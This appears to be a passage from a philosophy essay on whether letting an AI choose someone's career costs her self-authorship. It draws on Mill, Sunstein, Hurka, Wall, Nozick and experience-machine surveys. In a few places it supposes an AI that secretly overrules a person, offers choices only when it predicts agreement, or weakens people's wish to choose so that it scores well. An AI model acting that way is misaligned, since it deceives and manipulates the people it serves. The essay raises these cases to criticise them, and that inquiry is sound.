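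The first two reasons don't apply if we replace custom with Lena's AI, because its forecast is correct by stipulation and is about her, not the average engineer. Mill also points out that a man can't get a coat or boots to fit unless someone makes them to measure or he has a warehouseful to choose from, and that it is no easier to fit him with a life. This is a good argument against making everyone live alike, but an AI that knows Lena well can fit a life to her. When Mill adds that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", he could mean that it fits him, as Lena's life fits her, or that he arranged it himself, which Lena has done only in part.

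Mill's third reason holds even when an AI would choose better. He claims that perception, judgement, "discriminative feeling" and even moral preference "are exercised only in making a choice". Someone who chooses his own plan of life has to observe, foresee, gather material, decide, and hold firmly to his decision, while someone who lets the world choose for him needs only the ability to imitate. Mill grants that the second person might end up on a good path and out of harm's way, but asks what he would be worth as a human being.

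He goes on to imagine "automatons in human form" that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try legal cases, and even put up churches and say prayers. Mill thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for them, even the people of his own day, whom he considered starved specimens of what human nature could produce. His reason is that what people are like matters, as well as what gets done. That reason applies to Lena too, although her AI made one decision and she still does the engineering.

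Mill compares the faculties to muscles, which improve only with use, but we have stipulated that Lena decides as ably at 41 as she would have done otherwise. To show that she lost anything, he needs the further claim that using one's judgement is valuable apart from keeping it in shape. This is plausible, since a violinist who somehow kept her technique for ten years without playing would still have missed out on playing, which is what the technique is for. But Lena has kept using her judgement. She decides which water mains to replace, whom to hire and whether to stay. Mill thinks that people exercise these faculties in proportion to how much of their conduct they determine for themselves. By that measure, someone who delegates a single decision loses a little, but someone who delegates habitually loses a lot.

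### Sunstein's choice engines and McCord's reply

Mill's two kinds of argument have recently been separated in a dispute about AI. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, emphasises what he calls the epistemic foundations of freedom of choice in Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who both defend it by appealing to what people know. Sunstein defends "choice engines", AI tools that supply missing information and correct for the biases that lead people to harm their future selves. The law might authorise or even require these tools. He would leave people largely free to choose otherwise, because they care about different things, and he wants legal safeguards against deceptive or manipulative engines. He made a similar case for consumers in *Brave New World?* (2025).

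Brendan McCord, replying in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, says that Sunstein starts from Mill's claim that each person knows far more about her own affairs than anyone else can. If an AI knows her spending and her recurring mistakes better than she does, that reason for leaving her to choose gets weaker. McCord reports that Sunstein also calls the words of *On Liberty* epistemic "but the music is romantic". He objects that Sunstein then uses only the epistemic argument. McCord reads the "music" as the argument that choosing makes people better choosers.

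His example is a woman who accepts an engine's recommendation of a car. She may get a better car than she would have picked, and doing this once is harmless. If she does it for every important choice over ten years, she can still opt out, but she no longer has the judgement to do so sensibly. Deferring also reinforces itself, because the better the engine does, the more reasonable it is to defer and the less practice she gets. McCord cites a study by Bastani and colleagues of high-school students who practised with ChatGPT. Their practice scores were 48% higher, but they did 17% worse in exams taken without it. This is decent evidence that people can lose skills by relying on AI, at least at school. But a hedonist would also worry about lost skills, and Lena has not lost hers.

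McCord has another argument that does apply to her. He distinguishes agency, the capacity to get what one wants, from autonomy, the authorship of the standards by which one judges one's options. (Sen uses "agency" differently.) A choice engine has to treat some of a person's inclinations as biases and others as real preferences. If she leaves that sorting to the engine, she may get more of what she supposedly wants while having less say in what that is.

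If McCord is right, it matters a great deal who decided that the AI should judge jobs by satisfaction. If Lena asked it to find the job that would satisfy her most, she set the standard and the AI applied it. It would be worse if she cared mainly about doing good research and the AI treated this as a bias. Giving her the last word would then hardly help, because even if she read the forecast and accepted the Rotterdam job herself, the AI would still have decided what counted as a good choice.

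### Hurka on rejected options

Thomas Hurka offered a different argument in his article "Why Value Autonomy?" (1987) and returned to it in his book *Perfectionism* (1993). A person who chooses among several options makes one of them happen and prevents the others. In a passage that Wall quotes, Hurka concludes that this makes her "more widely active and practically efficacious".

If Lena had ten good offers and picked Rotterdam, she would be responsible for ten facts: that she works in Rotterdam and, for each of the nine other places, that she doesn't work there. If somebody had simply assigned her to Rotterdam, she would have the same job but be responsible for none of the nine rejections. So if it is good to be responsible for more of what happens in one's life, the Lena with ten offers has something extra. Lena actually had two offers. If she chose for herself, she is responsible for taking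 one and turning down the other, whereas if she delegated, the AI did both.

Wall describes a case that supports Hurka. You deliberate over several options, choose the one you think best, and later discover that it was the only one you had. Wall thinks you would judge that your choice had lacked something significant, even though you decided exactly as you would have with real alternatives. Hurka can explain this, because your decision didn't prevent anything. He can also explain what is wrong with an AI that returns a decision to Lena only when it predicts that she will agree with it. When she turns down Vienna, her decision doesn't prevent anything either, because the AI was never going to let her go there.

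Counting rejected options gives weight to trivial choices, since someone who picks one of ten breakfast cereals rejects nine. It also isn't clear what counts as one option. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* defines a person's option set as options of which she will end up with exactly one. That rules out double counting, but it doesn't determine how finely to divide the options. Rotterdam with a desk by the window and Rotterdam with a desk by the door are two options under this definition. If every rejection counted equally, a water company could do more for Lena's self-authorship by offering her fifty desks to choose from than anyone could by offering her a second career.

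Hurka therefore has to give rejections different weights. An obvious way is to weight each one by how much of the person's life the rejected option would have shaped. This fits the rest of *Perfectionism*, where he ranks goals more highly if they extend over a longer time and organise more of a person's other goals. On this measure, rejecting a career counts for a great deal and rejecting a desk for almost nothing, so having trivial options adds little value.

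Options can also be worthless without being trivial. Wall discusses someone who could spend his time counting pebbles on a beach. Doing so would contribute nothing to his life as an exercise of autonomy, but Wall thinks having the option might, since turning down something worthless in favour of something worthwhile can make a person more autonomous. He finds this most plausible where all the other options are good. Once someone has plenty of good options, Wall expects further worthless ones to add nothing, and he notes that more autonomy may stop benefiting people beyond some point. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* goes much further. It uses an impossibility theorem (a proof that certain conditions cannot all hold together) to argue that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value. Hurka attaches the value to what a person does with her options rather than to her having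 them. But she can only reject options she has, so he still needs an account of which extra options make a choice better.

Lena's case also raises a problem that weights don't solve. By choosing to delegate, she rejected deciding for herself, asking her sister and tossing a coin, and her choice settled which job she would have for ten years. That looks efficacious, as a general is when he leaves the details to his staff. She may also have used the weeks she saved to redesign a pumping station. Hurka's argument gives a good reason to think that choosing usually adds something to a life, but it allows her to make up for choosing less by being active in other ways.

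### Griffin on running one's own life

James Griffin's argument in *Well-Being* (1986) is more direct. He thinks that choosing one's own course is part of what makes a life human, and that people value this in addition to being happy. He would not let somebody else take charge of his life, even if he kept making a mess of it and the other person would do better. Because he appeals to what a human life is rather than to custom, he could say that the people of 2060 are missing something too.

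*Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* considers an argument of this kind and finds it unconvincing. The argument is that people value making their own important choices so much that they wouldn't give this up even if they were convinced that others would choose better. The counterexample is a woman called A, who has been autonomous but doesn't value autonomy as such. A defender might reply that A does value autonomy but cares more about the wellbeing that a satisfying job and a good marriage could have brought her. If the argument were right, though, she shouldn't care more about that wellbeing than about her autonomy.

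This is a fair objection to the claim that people would refuse at any price, but Griffin doesn't need that claim in Lena's case. To show that she is worse off in one respect, he only needs self-authorship to be worth something to her. A man who would move away from his closest friend for a huge salary, but not for a small rise, still values the friendship. A may value her autonomy in the same way.

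Griffin's refusal is harder to interpret. He might refuse because he doubts that the other person would do better, or because he would resent being controlled. Darwall would add that people have the authority to make such decisions whether or not doing so is good for them. Griffin is also refusing to let someone take over his whole life, while Lena gave up one decision. Few people would think that a doctor had led a less human life because she let her mother talk her into medicine at eighteen.

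Some defenders of AI would call Griffin biased, arguing that people who prefer choosing for themselves to getting better results make a fetish of the process. The Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, which opposes deferring to AI, presents and answers this argument. The charge is justified only if choosing has no value of its own, which Griffin's opponents would first have to show. A hedonist could equally call it a bias to prefer real friends to more entertaining company, and it would be one if friendship mattered only for the entertainment.

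### Wall on living autonomously

Wall assumes rather than argues that self-authorship is part of wellbeing, and works out what sort of good it would have to be. He treats it as one objective good among others, such as knowledge and achievement, though he thinks it may benefit a person more if she cares about it.

He calls the value of autonomy "adverbial", because it lies in how people pursue other things. Few people aim to be autonomous. They set out to restore a house or bring up children, and they are autonomous if they do this in certain ways and under the right conditions. So Lena couldn't compensate for delegating her career by reserving Sunday afternoons for self-authorship.

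Wall comes closest to an argument with an example based on an idea of Sen's. Someone has no significant options, but she gets the life she would have chosen, and gets it because she would have chosen it. Her life suits her, but she doesn't control it, and Wall thinks that anyone who finds this life deficient must think control matters as well as satisfaction. Lena had less control than this person in one way, since she would have chosen Vienna, but more in another, because she could have kept the decision.

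Wall also assumes that objective goods often have no single correct ranking. He takes the name for this, "creative pluralism", from Nozick, along with the idea that people's individuality shows in the gaps the rankings leave open. Nozick believes that the pattern someone makes of her whole life, by combining goods in her own way, is itself objectively valuable. Perhaps Lena turned down a well-paid job at 24 to study rivers, and at 28 went home for a year to look after her father. Neither decision was the only right one, but together they reflect something of who she is. When the AI chose Rotterdam, it filled the next gap according to predicted satisfaction. Her life may be just as coherent, but she didn't make that part of the pattern. If the AI filled every gap, the pattern would mostly reflect its rule for breaking ties.

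Wall answers the objection that Lena agreed to all this with a distinction Feinberg drew when discussing a puzzle in Mill. Mill regarded polygamous marriage among the Mormons as a kind of slavery for women, but he also believed that the women entered into it freely. If they did, they had autonomously chosen lives but not autonomous lives, because they did not go on making their own decisions. Wall thinks that this ongoing autonomy is what contributes to wellbeing, so a theory of wellbeing should count giving up one's future decisions as a loss, even when it is done freely. He does not object to binding commitments in general. A marriage between equals also closes off options, but it leaves both partners with plenty to decide.

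The Cosmos Institute describes a joke from late 2024, when a post on X invented the "Claude Boys", high-school students who carry an AI everywhere and constantly ask it what to do. Hundreds of people online played along. If one of them meant it, and resolved at seventeen, after careful thought, to follow Claude's instructions for the rest of his life, he would have chosen that life autonomously, but by Wall's standard there would be hardly any autonomy in it. Lena's consent doesn't make the Rotterdam decision hers either, but she has gone on making other decisions ever since, so in Wall's terms her life is autonomous except for that decision.

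On Wall's account, letting the AI decide might even give Lena more autonomy, because he thinks that autonomy over a lifetime takes precedence over autonomy during one part of it. If a professor in Vienna would have set her tasks for a decade, while in Rotterdam she runs her own projects, she may have more control over her life because she let the AI decide.

Wall calls an option "vital" if a person needs it to carry on with the life she has already chosen. A man who has organised his life around a family farm, for example, needs to be able to keep farming. If Lena had spent eight years preparing for the exact research Vienna offered, the AI would have ended a project that was already hers, and she would have lost much more than one decision.

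### An admirable life or a better one

Someone could accept most of these arguments and still deny that they are about wellbeing. A climber who reaches the summit without bottled oxygen has done something more impressive than one who uses it, but he isn't obviously better off. Perhaps running one's own life is also impressive without making one better off. Mill seems open to this objection when he asks about a person's "comparative worth as a human being", though he also writes that people who develop their individuality become more valuable to themselves and live fuller lives. Hurka barely disputes it, since he presents the development of human nature as good without claiming that it is good for the person who achieves it.

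Wall deals with the objection by separating two ideals. Autonomy could be an excellence, as the philosopher Stanley Benn thought, so that achieving it makes a life finer. Or it could be a component of wellbeing, so that it makes a life better for the person living it. Wall is concerned with autonomy as a component of wellbeing. He accepts that achieving an excellence contributes to a person's good, but he doesn't rest the value of autonomy on its being an excellence. The distinction clarifies what a perfectionist has to establish, but a perfectionist still needs an argument that autonomy is a component of wellbeing.

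Darwall holds that what is good for someone is what a person who cared about her would want for her sake. This offers a way to test whether what is admirable is also good for the person. If a soldier dies holding a bridge so that a town can escape, his friends may admire him for the rest of their lives and still wish, for his sake, that he had survived. Here, what is admirable clearly differs from what is good for him.

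If the Claude Boy is healthy and contented at forty but hasn't decided anything important since he was seventeen, his sister might well feel sorry for him, which is different from thinking less of him. People feel sorry for someone when they think his life is going badly for him, so if her reaction is appropriate, it supports Wall's assumption. Hardly anyone would feel sorry for Lena on learning how she got her job, which suggests that any loss in her case is small. But the sister's pity is good evidence only if she is responding to her brother's life as it is. If she is imagining how bored and trapped she would feel in his place, she may be pitying him for feelings he has never had.

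## The reply from hedonism and from theories of satisfaction

The sister may be pitying her brother for boredom he has never felt. Hedonists suspect that people make a similar mistake about Lena when they imagine a machine running their own career, dislike the thought, and conclude that something is missing from her life, although she doesn't feel that anything is missing.

### The hedonist argument

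Applied to Lena, the argument is short:

1. Only her experiences can make her life go better or worse for her.
2. They make it go better by being pleasant and worse by being painful.
3. By stipulation, her decade in Rotterdam was more pleasant and less painful than a decade in Vienna would have been.
4. So she is better off overall, and she is not worse off in any respect.

The second half of step 4 follows because hedonists count only one kind of good. Lena may have missed the pleasure of making up her mind, but she had more pleasure later, which to a hedonist is the same kind of good. For a hedonist, the two Lenas of the matched pair, who both work in Rotterdam and feel the same about it, are equally well off.

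Some people who aren't hedonists accept the first premise. Kraut (2024) sees no value in virtue that involves no conscious thoughts, feelings or desires. He would also rather say that a life goes well because of a sense of accomplishment than because of accomplishment itself. Someone who agrees with him can still reject the second premise. Weighing Vienna against Rotterdam for three weeks is an experience, and it might be valuable even if it was mostly worry. On this view Lena missed something by delegating, but a convincing illusion of having decided would have been just as good for her.

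The second premise needs an account of pleasure. *Hedonism Reconsidered* (Crisp 2003), a workshop paper by the Roger Crisp who criticised Raz, defines an enjoyable experience as one that a person wants, while she is having it, because of how it feels. (In the version he published in 2006, Crisp defended the older view that enjoyment has a feeling of its own.) But if Lena's wanting an experience can make it good for her, why can't her wanting to choose her own job make that good for her too? Crisp answers that something must be both an experience and liked to be good for her, and that this restriction isn't arbitrary because many people feel strongly that wellbeing is a matter of conscious experience. A defender of self-authorship doesn't share that feeling, or doesn't trust it.

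Crisp has a better argument. He describes a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and runs her own life, but takes no pleasure in any of it. It is hard to believe that this life is worth much to her. If it isn't, self-authorship adds nothing when enjoyment is absent. It could still add something when enjoyment is present, as it is in Lena's case. Raz could accept this, since he thinks people have to pursue their goals wholeheartedly. Crisp asks why something that contributes alongside enjoyment couldn't also contribute on its own. But many things contribute only in combination, as a sail helps to move a boat only when there is wind.

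### Why choosing might only seem valuable in itself

Crisp admits that most people recoil from what hedonism implies about cases like these, many even after thinking it over, and he tries to explain why. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it than people who care about other things, such as achievement or independence, for their own sake. A utilitarian might similarly say that following a firm rule against lying has better results than calculating each time. Choosing one's own job has usually led to a job one likes, since nobody else knew enough, or cared enough, to choose better. Someone who has learned this will value choosing for its own sake, even in the unusual case where it doesn't bring more pleasure.

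In Crisp's evolutionary account, hunter-gatherer groups probably rewarded their most successful members with food and esteem, which would have taught people to prize achievement and, with it, individuality. He says that some cultures seem to have managed without individuality, whereas all human beings have sought pleasure and avoided pain.

This explanation fits Lena's case well. In the past, when somebody else chose a person's career, it was usually a parent, a guild or a planning office with poor information and its own interests. People's intuitions developed before AI systems like hers existed.

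But the origin of a value doesn't settle whether it is real. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill gives much the same account of money. People first want it for what it buys, but many come to want it for itself, and it becomes part of their happiness. He didn't think they were confused, and he used the example to argue that virtue can become part of happiness in the same way. Pleasure also has a history. Sugar tastes good because calories kept our ancestors alive, and no hedonist concludes that the taste is worthless. Crisp replies that pleasure still seems good once we know its history. Many people would say the same about running their own lives, so he needs a further reason to trust their judgment about pleasure but not about this.

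We can test this explanation. Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, points out that intuitions don't always respond to stipulation, so worries about error or manipulation may linger. She recommends describing details that would make these worries irrelevant, and thinks the reaction may then become less negative. For Lena, we could describe thousands of people who have used the same system for thirty years, with interviews at every stage. If your sense that she lost something fades as you read the interviews, the hedonist's explanation was probably right about you. That would be weaker evidence if the feeling faded because you had used such a system yourself for thirty years, since people also get used to real losses.

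Two of Crisp's other arguments target self-authorship more directly, and both are weaker. He suggests that anyone sympathetic to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, should be wary of caring who brings an outcome about. But a consequentialist can count this by using Sen's comprehensive outcomes, which include how a state of affairs came about. Crisp also says that autonomy seems to require free will, which people may not have. But the Lena who weighed the offers did something different from the Lena who delegated, and that would be true even if physics had determined both actions.

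### Nozick's three machines

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from *The Experience Machine*, a passage in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He describes three machines, but most later discussion covers only one.

Nozick's experience machine gives people any experiences they like. They float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, and believe that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug in for life. He thinks we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them, to be people of a certain kind, and to be in contact with something that human beings didn't make up.

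This is a poor match for Lena. Her water mains and her colleagues exist, and she is a definite sort of person, with ten years of engineering behind her. Her life has almost everything Nozick finds missing in the tank. The exception is "actually (and freely) choosing", which Nozick, returning to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989), included among the things people want to be real.

The transformation machine turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be. Nozick thinks nobody would use it to become brave and kind and then climb into the tank, so people must care about more than their experiences and their character. Lena's AI did not change her character, but the machine could give her, without any practice, the ability to decide as well at 41 as she would have otherwise.

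The result machine produces in the real world whatever results a person would have produced. If she would have written a novel, the novel exists and people read it. She can also have a fine character and pleasant experiences, so all she lacks is having done it herself. Nozick says the most disturbing thing about these machines is "their living of our lives for us". He suggests that people want to live, which he points out is an active verb, and that no machine can do this for them.

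Of the three, the result machine is the closest to an AI that chooses well, since the results are real and only the route to them is different. But it reproduces what the person would have done, so it would have sent Lena to Vienna, whereas her AI departed from what she would have done because the result was better. The result machine also takes over both the choosing and the work, while Lena's AI settled one choice and left her to do the job. Someone horrified by the result machine may mostly be horrified by a life with nothing to do. We would learn more about self-authorship from a machine that made every important choice and left people to carry it out.

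A hedonist will ask how the owner of a result machine spends her days. If it writes her novels, she misses the absorption of writing and will probably be bored, which is reason enough not to use it. If we stipulate that she is never bored, the hedonist will say she is missing nothing. Nozick offers little answer to this in 1974. He reports his reaction, says the issue may be connected with free will, and declines to go into the details.

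### Surveys about the experience machine

Philosophers used to assume that nearly everyone would refuse the experience machine, but they have since tested this. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) gave Nozick's scenario to first-year students and found that 84% preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter version and found that 71% of their participants preferred reality.

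In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the usual question about the experience machine. He asked students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along, then asked whether they wanted to leave it for a real life, which he described differently to different groups. In his view, people mostly want to keep whatever life they are used to, which economists call status quo bias. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still defends this explanation and adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

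Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking students about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. A small majority said the machine would be best for Boris himself. But Boris was much happier in the machine, and Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that people could value reality and still value so much pleasure more. Rowland therefore made Boris equally happy in both lives, and nearly everyone chose reality. Of the eight who didn't, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

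The later surveys in Weijers (2018), *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested another explanation, that people refuse the machine because they don't want to lose their friends and family.

| Study | Participants | Choice | Preferred reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard (2010) | 24 students | Stay in the machine or wake up in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| De Brigard (2010) | 24 students | Stay in the machine or wake up as a rich artist in Monaco | 50% |
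| Weijers (2014) | 79 students | Nozick's original scenario | 84% |
| Weijers (2014) | 77 students | Boris, much happier in the machine | 45% |
| Rowland | 81 people online | Boris, equally happy in both | 90% |
| Weijers (2018) | 140 people online | Enter a much more enjoyable machine | 58% |
| Weijers (2018) | 101 people online | The same, but family and friends are entering machines of their own | 32% |

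These studies show that a refusal to plug in is much weaker evidence against hedonism than philosophers used to think. They show very little about self-authorship, because someone who enters the machine gives up real friends, real achievements and contact with the world as well as real choices. The last two rows suggest that losing friends and family accounts for a good deal of the reluctance.

Weijers's Boris survey comes closer to Lena's case in one respect, because its two versions differed on whether people in the machine really made their own decisions. In 2011 he told students that they did, and in the later version he said that it only felt as if they did. With real autonomy, 60% chose the machine for Boris (75 of 124), compared with 55% (42 of 77) when the autonomy was only a feeling. A defender of self-authorship would predict a difference in this direction, but with samples this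 small, a gap of about six points could easily be chance. The two groups were also different students, and some of them may have missed the phrase. Still, if people cared enormously about really choosing, the gap would probably be larger.

A survey about the two Lenas would be more useful. It would probably come out like Rowland's, with most people preferring the life in which she chose for herself. But Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, describe a problem with such comparisons, which they call the Freebie Problem. If two lives are identical except that one includes an extra good, the extra interferes with people's judgement, since they might pick that life just in case the extra is worth something. Rowland's participants weren't all hedging, since most of them explained that reality matters in itself and only one of the 73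 said it made no difference. Even so, about 90% of people would choose the life with the extra good whether that good was tiny or huge, so the matched pair can help us find out whether self-authorship contributes to wellbeing, but not how much.

Philosophers shouldn't assume that their own reactions are more reliable than laypeople's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports a 2018 study by Löhr, who found that among people who chose reality, 39% of the laypeople and 46% of the philosophers had failed to imagine the case as described. Some, for example, worried that the machine would break down.

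### Wanting to choose for oneself

Desire theorists can say that Lena lost something if she wanted to choose her own career. Suppose she did, but cared more about having a satisfying decade. Delegating then frustrated the first desire and satisfied the second, so she is worse off in one respect but better off overall. If she never cared who chose, then on their view she lost nothing by delegating.

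Her desires may also change. If she wanted to choose for herself at 31 but no longer minds at 41, most desire theorists would say the loss has disappeared, or at least stopped growing. Some would always count the old desire, but few people think a contented dentist is worse off because she wanted to be an astronaut when she was six.

Desire theory explains some things that hedonism can't. If an AI secretly overrules a woman who wants to run her own life, it frustrates her desire even if she never finds out. The theory also allows self-authorship to matter more to some people's wellbeing than to others', which seems right, since some people care a great deal about making their own way and others hardly at all. But it has trouble with people who want very little. The encyclopedia points out that some people want to enter the experience machine, so a desire theorist has to say that they would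 be better off inside, which most people find hard to accept. Similarly, if the Claude Boy wants only to follow instructions, the theory implies that he loses nothing by following them all his life.

It is worse if he wants so little because of how he has lived. Philosophers call desires that shrink to fit what someone can get adaptive preferences, as when the fox in Aesop's fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen argued that people who have been poor or dominated for a long time may learn to be content with little, and that their contentment is a bad measure of their wellbeing. An AI that scored itself by how well people's desires were satisfied could score well by letting Lena choose, or by weakening her wish to choose. We stipulated that her AI did not deliberately manipulate her, but years of convenience could have a similar effect.

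Hedonists have the same problem. Crisp imagines an angel who offers a soul the very long life of an oyster and will adjust the soul's desires so that it enjoys the oyster's mild pleasures intensely. Crisp says the hedonist must accept that the oyster life could then be the better one for that soul. The hedonist would also have to welcome an AI that changed people so that they found it blissful to be managed.

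If Lena says at 41 that she doesn't mind not having chosen, we could test whether she has just adapted by offering her the next big choice and promising that it will turn out equally well whether she or the AI makes it. If she takes it, she probably minded all along. If she hands it back, her indifference is more likely to be real. But the objection about adaptation also applies to people who love choosing. Until now, nobody has had an adviser as good as Lena's AI, so people had to choose for themselves, and they may have learned to like it because they had to do it.

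### Sumner's condition on satisfaction

Some philosophers think that a life goes well to the extent that the person is satisfied with it as a whole. On a simple version of this view, Lena's life goes well because she is satisfied with it. L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), adds that the satisfaction must be informed and autonomous. Satisfaction is informed if it doesn't depend on ignorance or mistakes that would matter to the person if she discovered them, as a husband's happiness does when his marriage is secretly a sham. It is autonomous if the standards she judges her life by are her own, rather than the product of manipulation or of an upbringing that taught her to expect little.

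Lena meets both conditions. She knows that the AI accepted the job for her, and we can suppose that she would be just as satisfied if she knew everything about the life she would have had in Vienna. Her standards are also her own, because she already had them when she moved to Rotterdam. Sumner's kind of autonomy depends on how she came to judge her life as she does, not on who picked her job.

The Claude Boy's case is different. If he learned from an AI at seventeen that a good life is a calm one, and has never questioned this, his contentment at forty is little evidence of how well his life is going. Sumner's condition thus protects what McCord calls autonomy, the authorship of one's standards. But it is only a condition for satisfaction to count, so once Lena's standards are her own, making more decisions doesn't make her satisfaction count for more.

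Sumner refuses to count some people's satisfaction because of where it came from, so he may seem to be tacitly treating self-authorship as an objective good. He can fairly reply that a person's satisfaction matters because it is her own verdict on her life, and a verdict somebody else planted in her isn't hers. This gives a reason to exclude planted verdicts, but not to want lives in which people make as many choices as possible.

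### Whether self-direction makes people happier

Even if self-authorship isn't part of wellbeing, hedonists and satisfaction theorists should care about it if it reliably causes happiness. Many psychologists think it does. According to self-determination theory, which grew out of Edward Deci's experiments in the early 1970s, people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and close relationships. *A Self-Determination Theory account of Self-Authorship* (Arvanitis and Kalliris, 2017) connects this theory with Raz's.

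In a 1971 experiment, Deci rewarded people for working on a puzzle they already enjoyed, and the reward made them less interested in it. In 1989, Ryan and Connell compared people's reasons for acting. Those who acted for rewards or to avoid punishment took less interest in what they were doing. Those who acted out of guilt or a need for approval were more anxious, and those who endorsed their goals enjoyed life more and coped better. Deci's experiment is evidence of causation, but only about the effect of rewards on interest in puzzles. Ryan and Connell found correlations, and the causation could partly run the other way, since cheerful people probably find it easier to endorse what they are doing.

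These psychologists measure whether people feel that they have a choice, act willingly, and see themselves as the source of what they do. Arvanitis and Kalliris make clear that this concerns the person's experience, not an outside standard. Lena endorses her work and does it gladly, so she could score as high as the Lena who chose for herself. If self-determination theory is right about what people need, she may well have what she needs.

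There is also evidence about people who did and didn't choose to leave work. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review of what is known about people without paid jobs, Chan, Bales and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report that 20–30% of retired people regard their retirement as forced. Those who retired voluntarily have better physical and mental wellbeing, even when researchers control for health, income and the kind of job they had. Unemployment, which people by definition don't choose, lowers life satisfaction and mental health. Chan and colleagues conclude that agency and choice are a critical determinant of wellbeing.

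For Lena's purposes this conclusion goes too far. A man whose employer pushes him out at 60 loses a job he wanted as well as a choice. Bad health can both force someone to retire and make her miserable, and researchers can control only for what they have measured. An unhappy pensioner may also be readier to describe her retirement as forced. Studies of factory closures avoid some of these problems, because an individual worker doesn't cause the closure. They are good evidence that losing a job does harm, but they don't show how much of the harm comes from not having decided to leave. To find that out, we would need to study people who didn't choose but got something that suited them, such as workers whose employer retired them in the month they had been planning to go.

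The closest study in the review is of mothers, whose wellbeing depended most on whether their situation matched their wishes. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job did worse even than mothers who worked because they needed the money and would rather have been at home, and they did worst overall. Lena's situation matches her wishes, so by this measure she is doing well.

Some of the harm may have little to do with choice. Chan and colleagues describe a German study of unemployed people who reached retirement age and became pensioners. Their income and daily routine hardly changed, but they became considerably more satisfied with their lives. They hadn't chosen to get older, but nobody expected them to work any more. A British study likewise found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner or neighbours are also out of work. If Lena minds being the only one of her friends whose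 AI picked her career, she might stop minding once theirs did too.

The kind of happiness also matters. Some research in the review finds that unemployed people feel about as good from day to day as people with jobs, partly because they have more leisure, but are much less satisfied with their lives. A hedonist should conclude that unemployment harms them little, and a life-satisfaction theorist that it harms them a lot. Anyone who claims that self-direction makes people happier should therefore say whether they mean people's mood or their opinion of their lives.

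None of this evidence distinguishes being in control from feeling in control. The AI in Lena's case returns a decision to her only when it predicts that she will agree with it. She would feel like the author of everything she did, and she would score high on a psychologist's questionnaire about autonomy. If self-direction is good only because of how it makes people feel, that AI would give her everything that is valuable about it.

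## Whether self-authorship belongs on a list of objective goods

Objective-list theorists can object that feeling like the author of her life isn't enough for Lena, just as feeling popular doesn't give a man friends at work if his colleagues only pretend to like him. But the objection succeeds only if self-authorship is on the list of things that are good for people, and philosophers' published lists differ on whether it is.

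### What the lists include

Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, and Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, include autonomy on their lists of objective goods. Christopher Heathwood's rough first list has freedom and rational activity instead. John Finnis, a legal philosopher in the natural-law tradition, includes what he calls practical reasonableness. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, includes nothing similar.

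| Author | Goods on the list | Closest to self-authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Hooker | Pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge, autonomy | Autonomy |
| Rice (examples only) | Loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement, pleasure | Autonomy |
| Heathwood | Happiness, knowledge, friendship, freedom, rational activity, creative activity, being respected | Freedom, rational activity |
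| Finnis | Life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness, religion | Practical reasonableness |
| Fletcher | Achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue | None |

Fletcher explains that he left autonomy off his list, along with love, freedom and a few other candidates, because he had no space to test them, so the omission doesn't count against self-authorship. It would probably fit his list quite well, because every good on it requires the person to have some positive attitude. Nobody can be friends with someone she doesn't care about, or achieve something she never aimed at. This respects Peter Railton's point that something can hardly be good for a person if she is completely indifferent to it. A decision of Lena's own would normally express something she cares about, so it would be no odder on the list than achievement is.

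Fletcher also answers the complaint that list theorists can't explain why the things on their lists are good. He distinguishes enumerative theories, which list the things that are good for people, from explanatory theories, which explain why those things are good. For example, the Ten Commandments list wrong acts, while the theory that acts are wrong because God forbids them explains why they are wrong. Hedonism is also enumerative, with pleasure as the only item on its list, and hedonists can't say much about why it is good for people. Since all explanation stops somewhere, a list theorist may hold that self-authorship is good for Lena without deriving this from anything deeper, but the theorist still needs some evidence that it belongs on the list.

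Rice appeals to people's considered judgements about good lives. He adds that we have no conceptual reason to expect all the goods to share one underlying feature. Heathwood says only that it seems sensible to want the things on his list. These are reasons for having a list of several goods, but none of them singles out self-authorship.

Finnis doesn't argue for his seven goods, because he thinks they are self-evident and can't be proved. He doesn't infer them from human urges either, since people also have an urge to take more than their share. One of the seven, practical reasonableness, is using one's intelligence to choose what to do and how to live, and to shape one's own character. It requires some freedom, and a person's actions must carry out her own priorities. People take part in this good by deciding how to pursue the other six, so it resembles what Wall calls an adverbial value.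 Finnis counts liberty and opportunity as means to a good life, so he wouldn't say that having two offers was good in itself for Lena. What counts is what she did with them, and she used her intelligence to decide whether to delegate but not to decide where to work.

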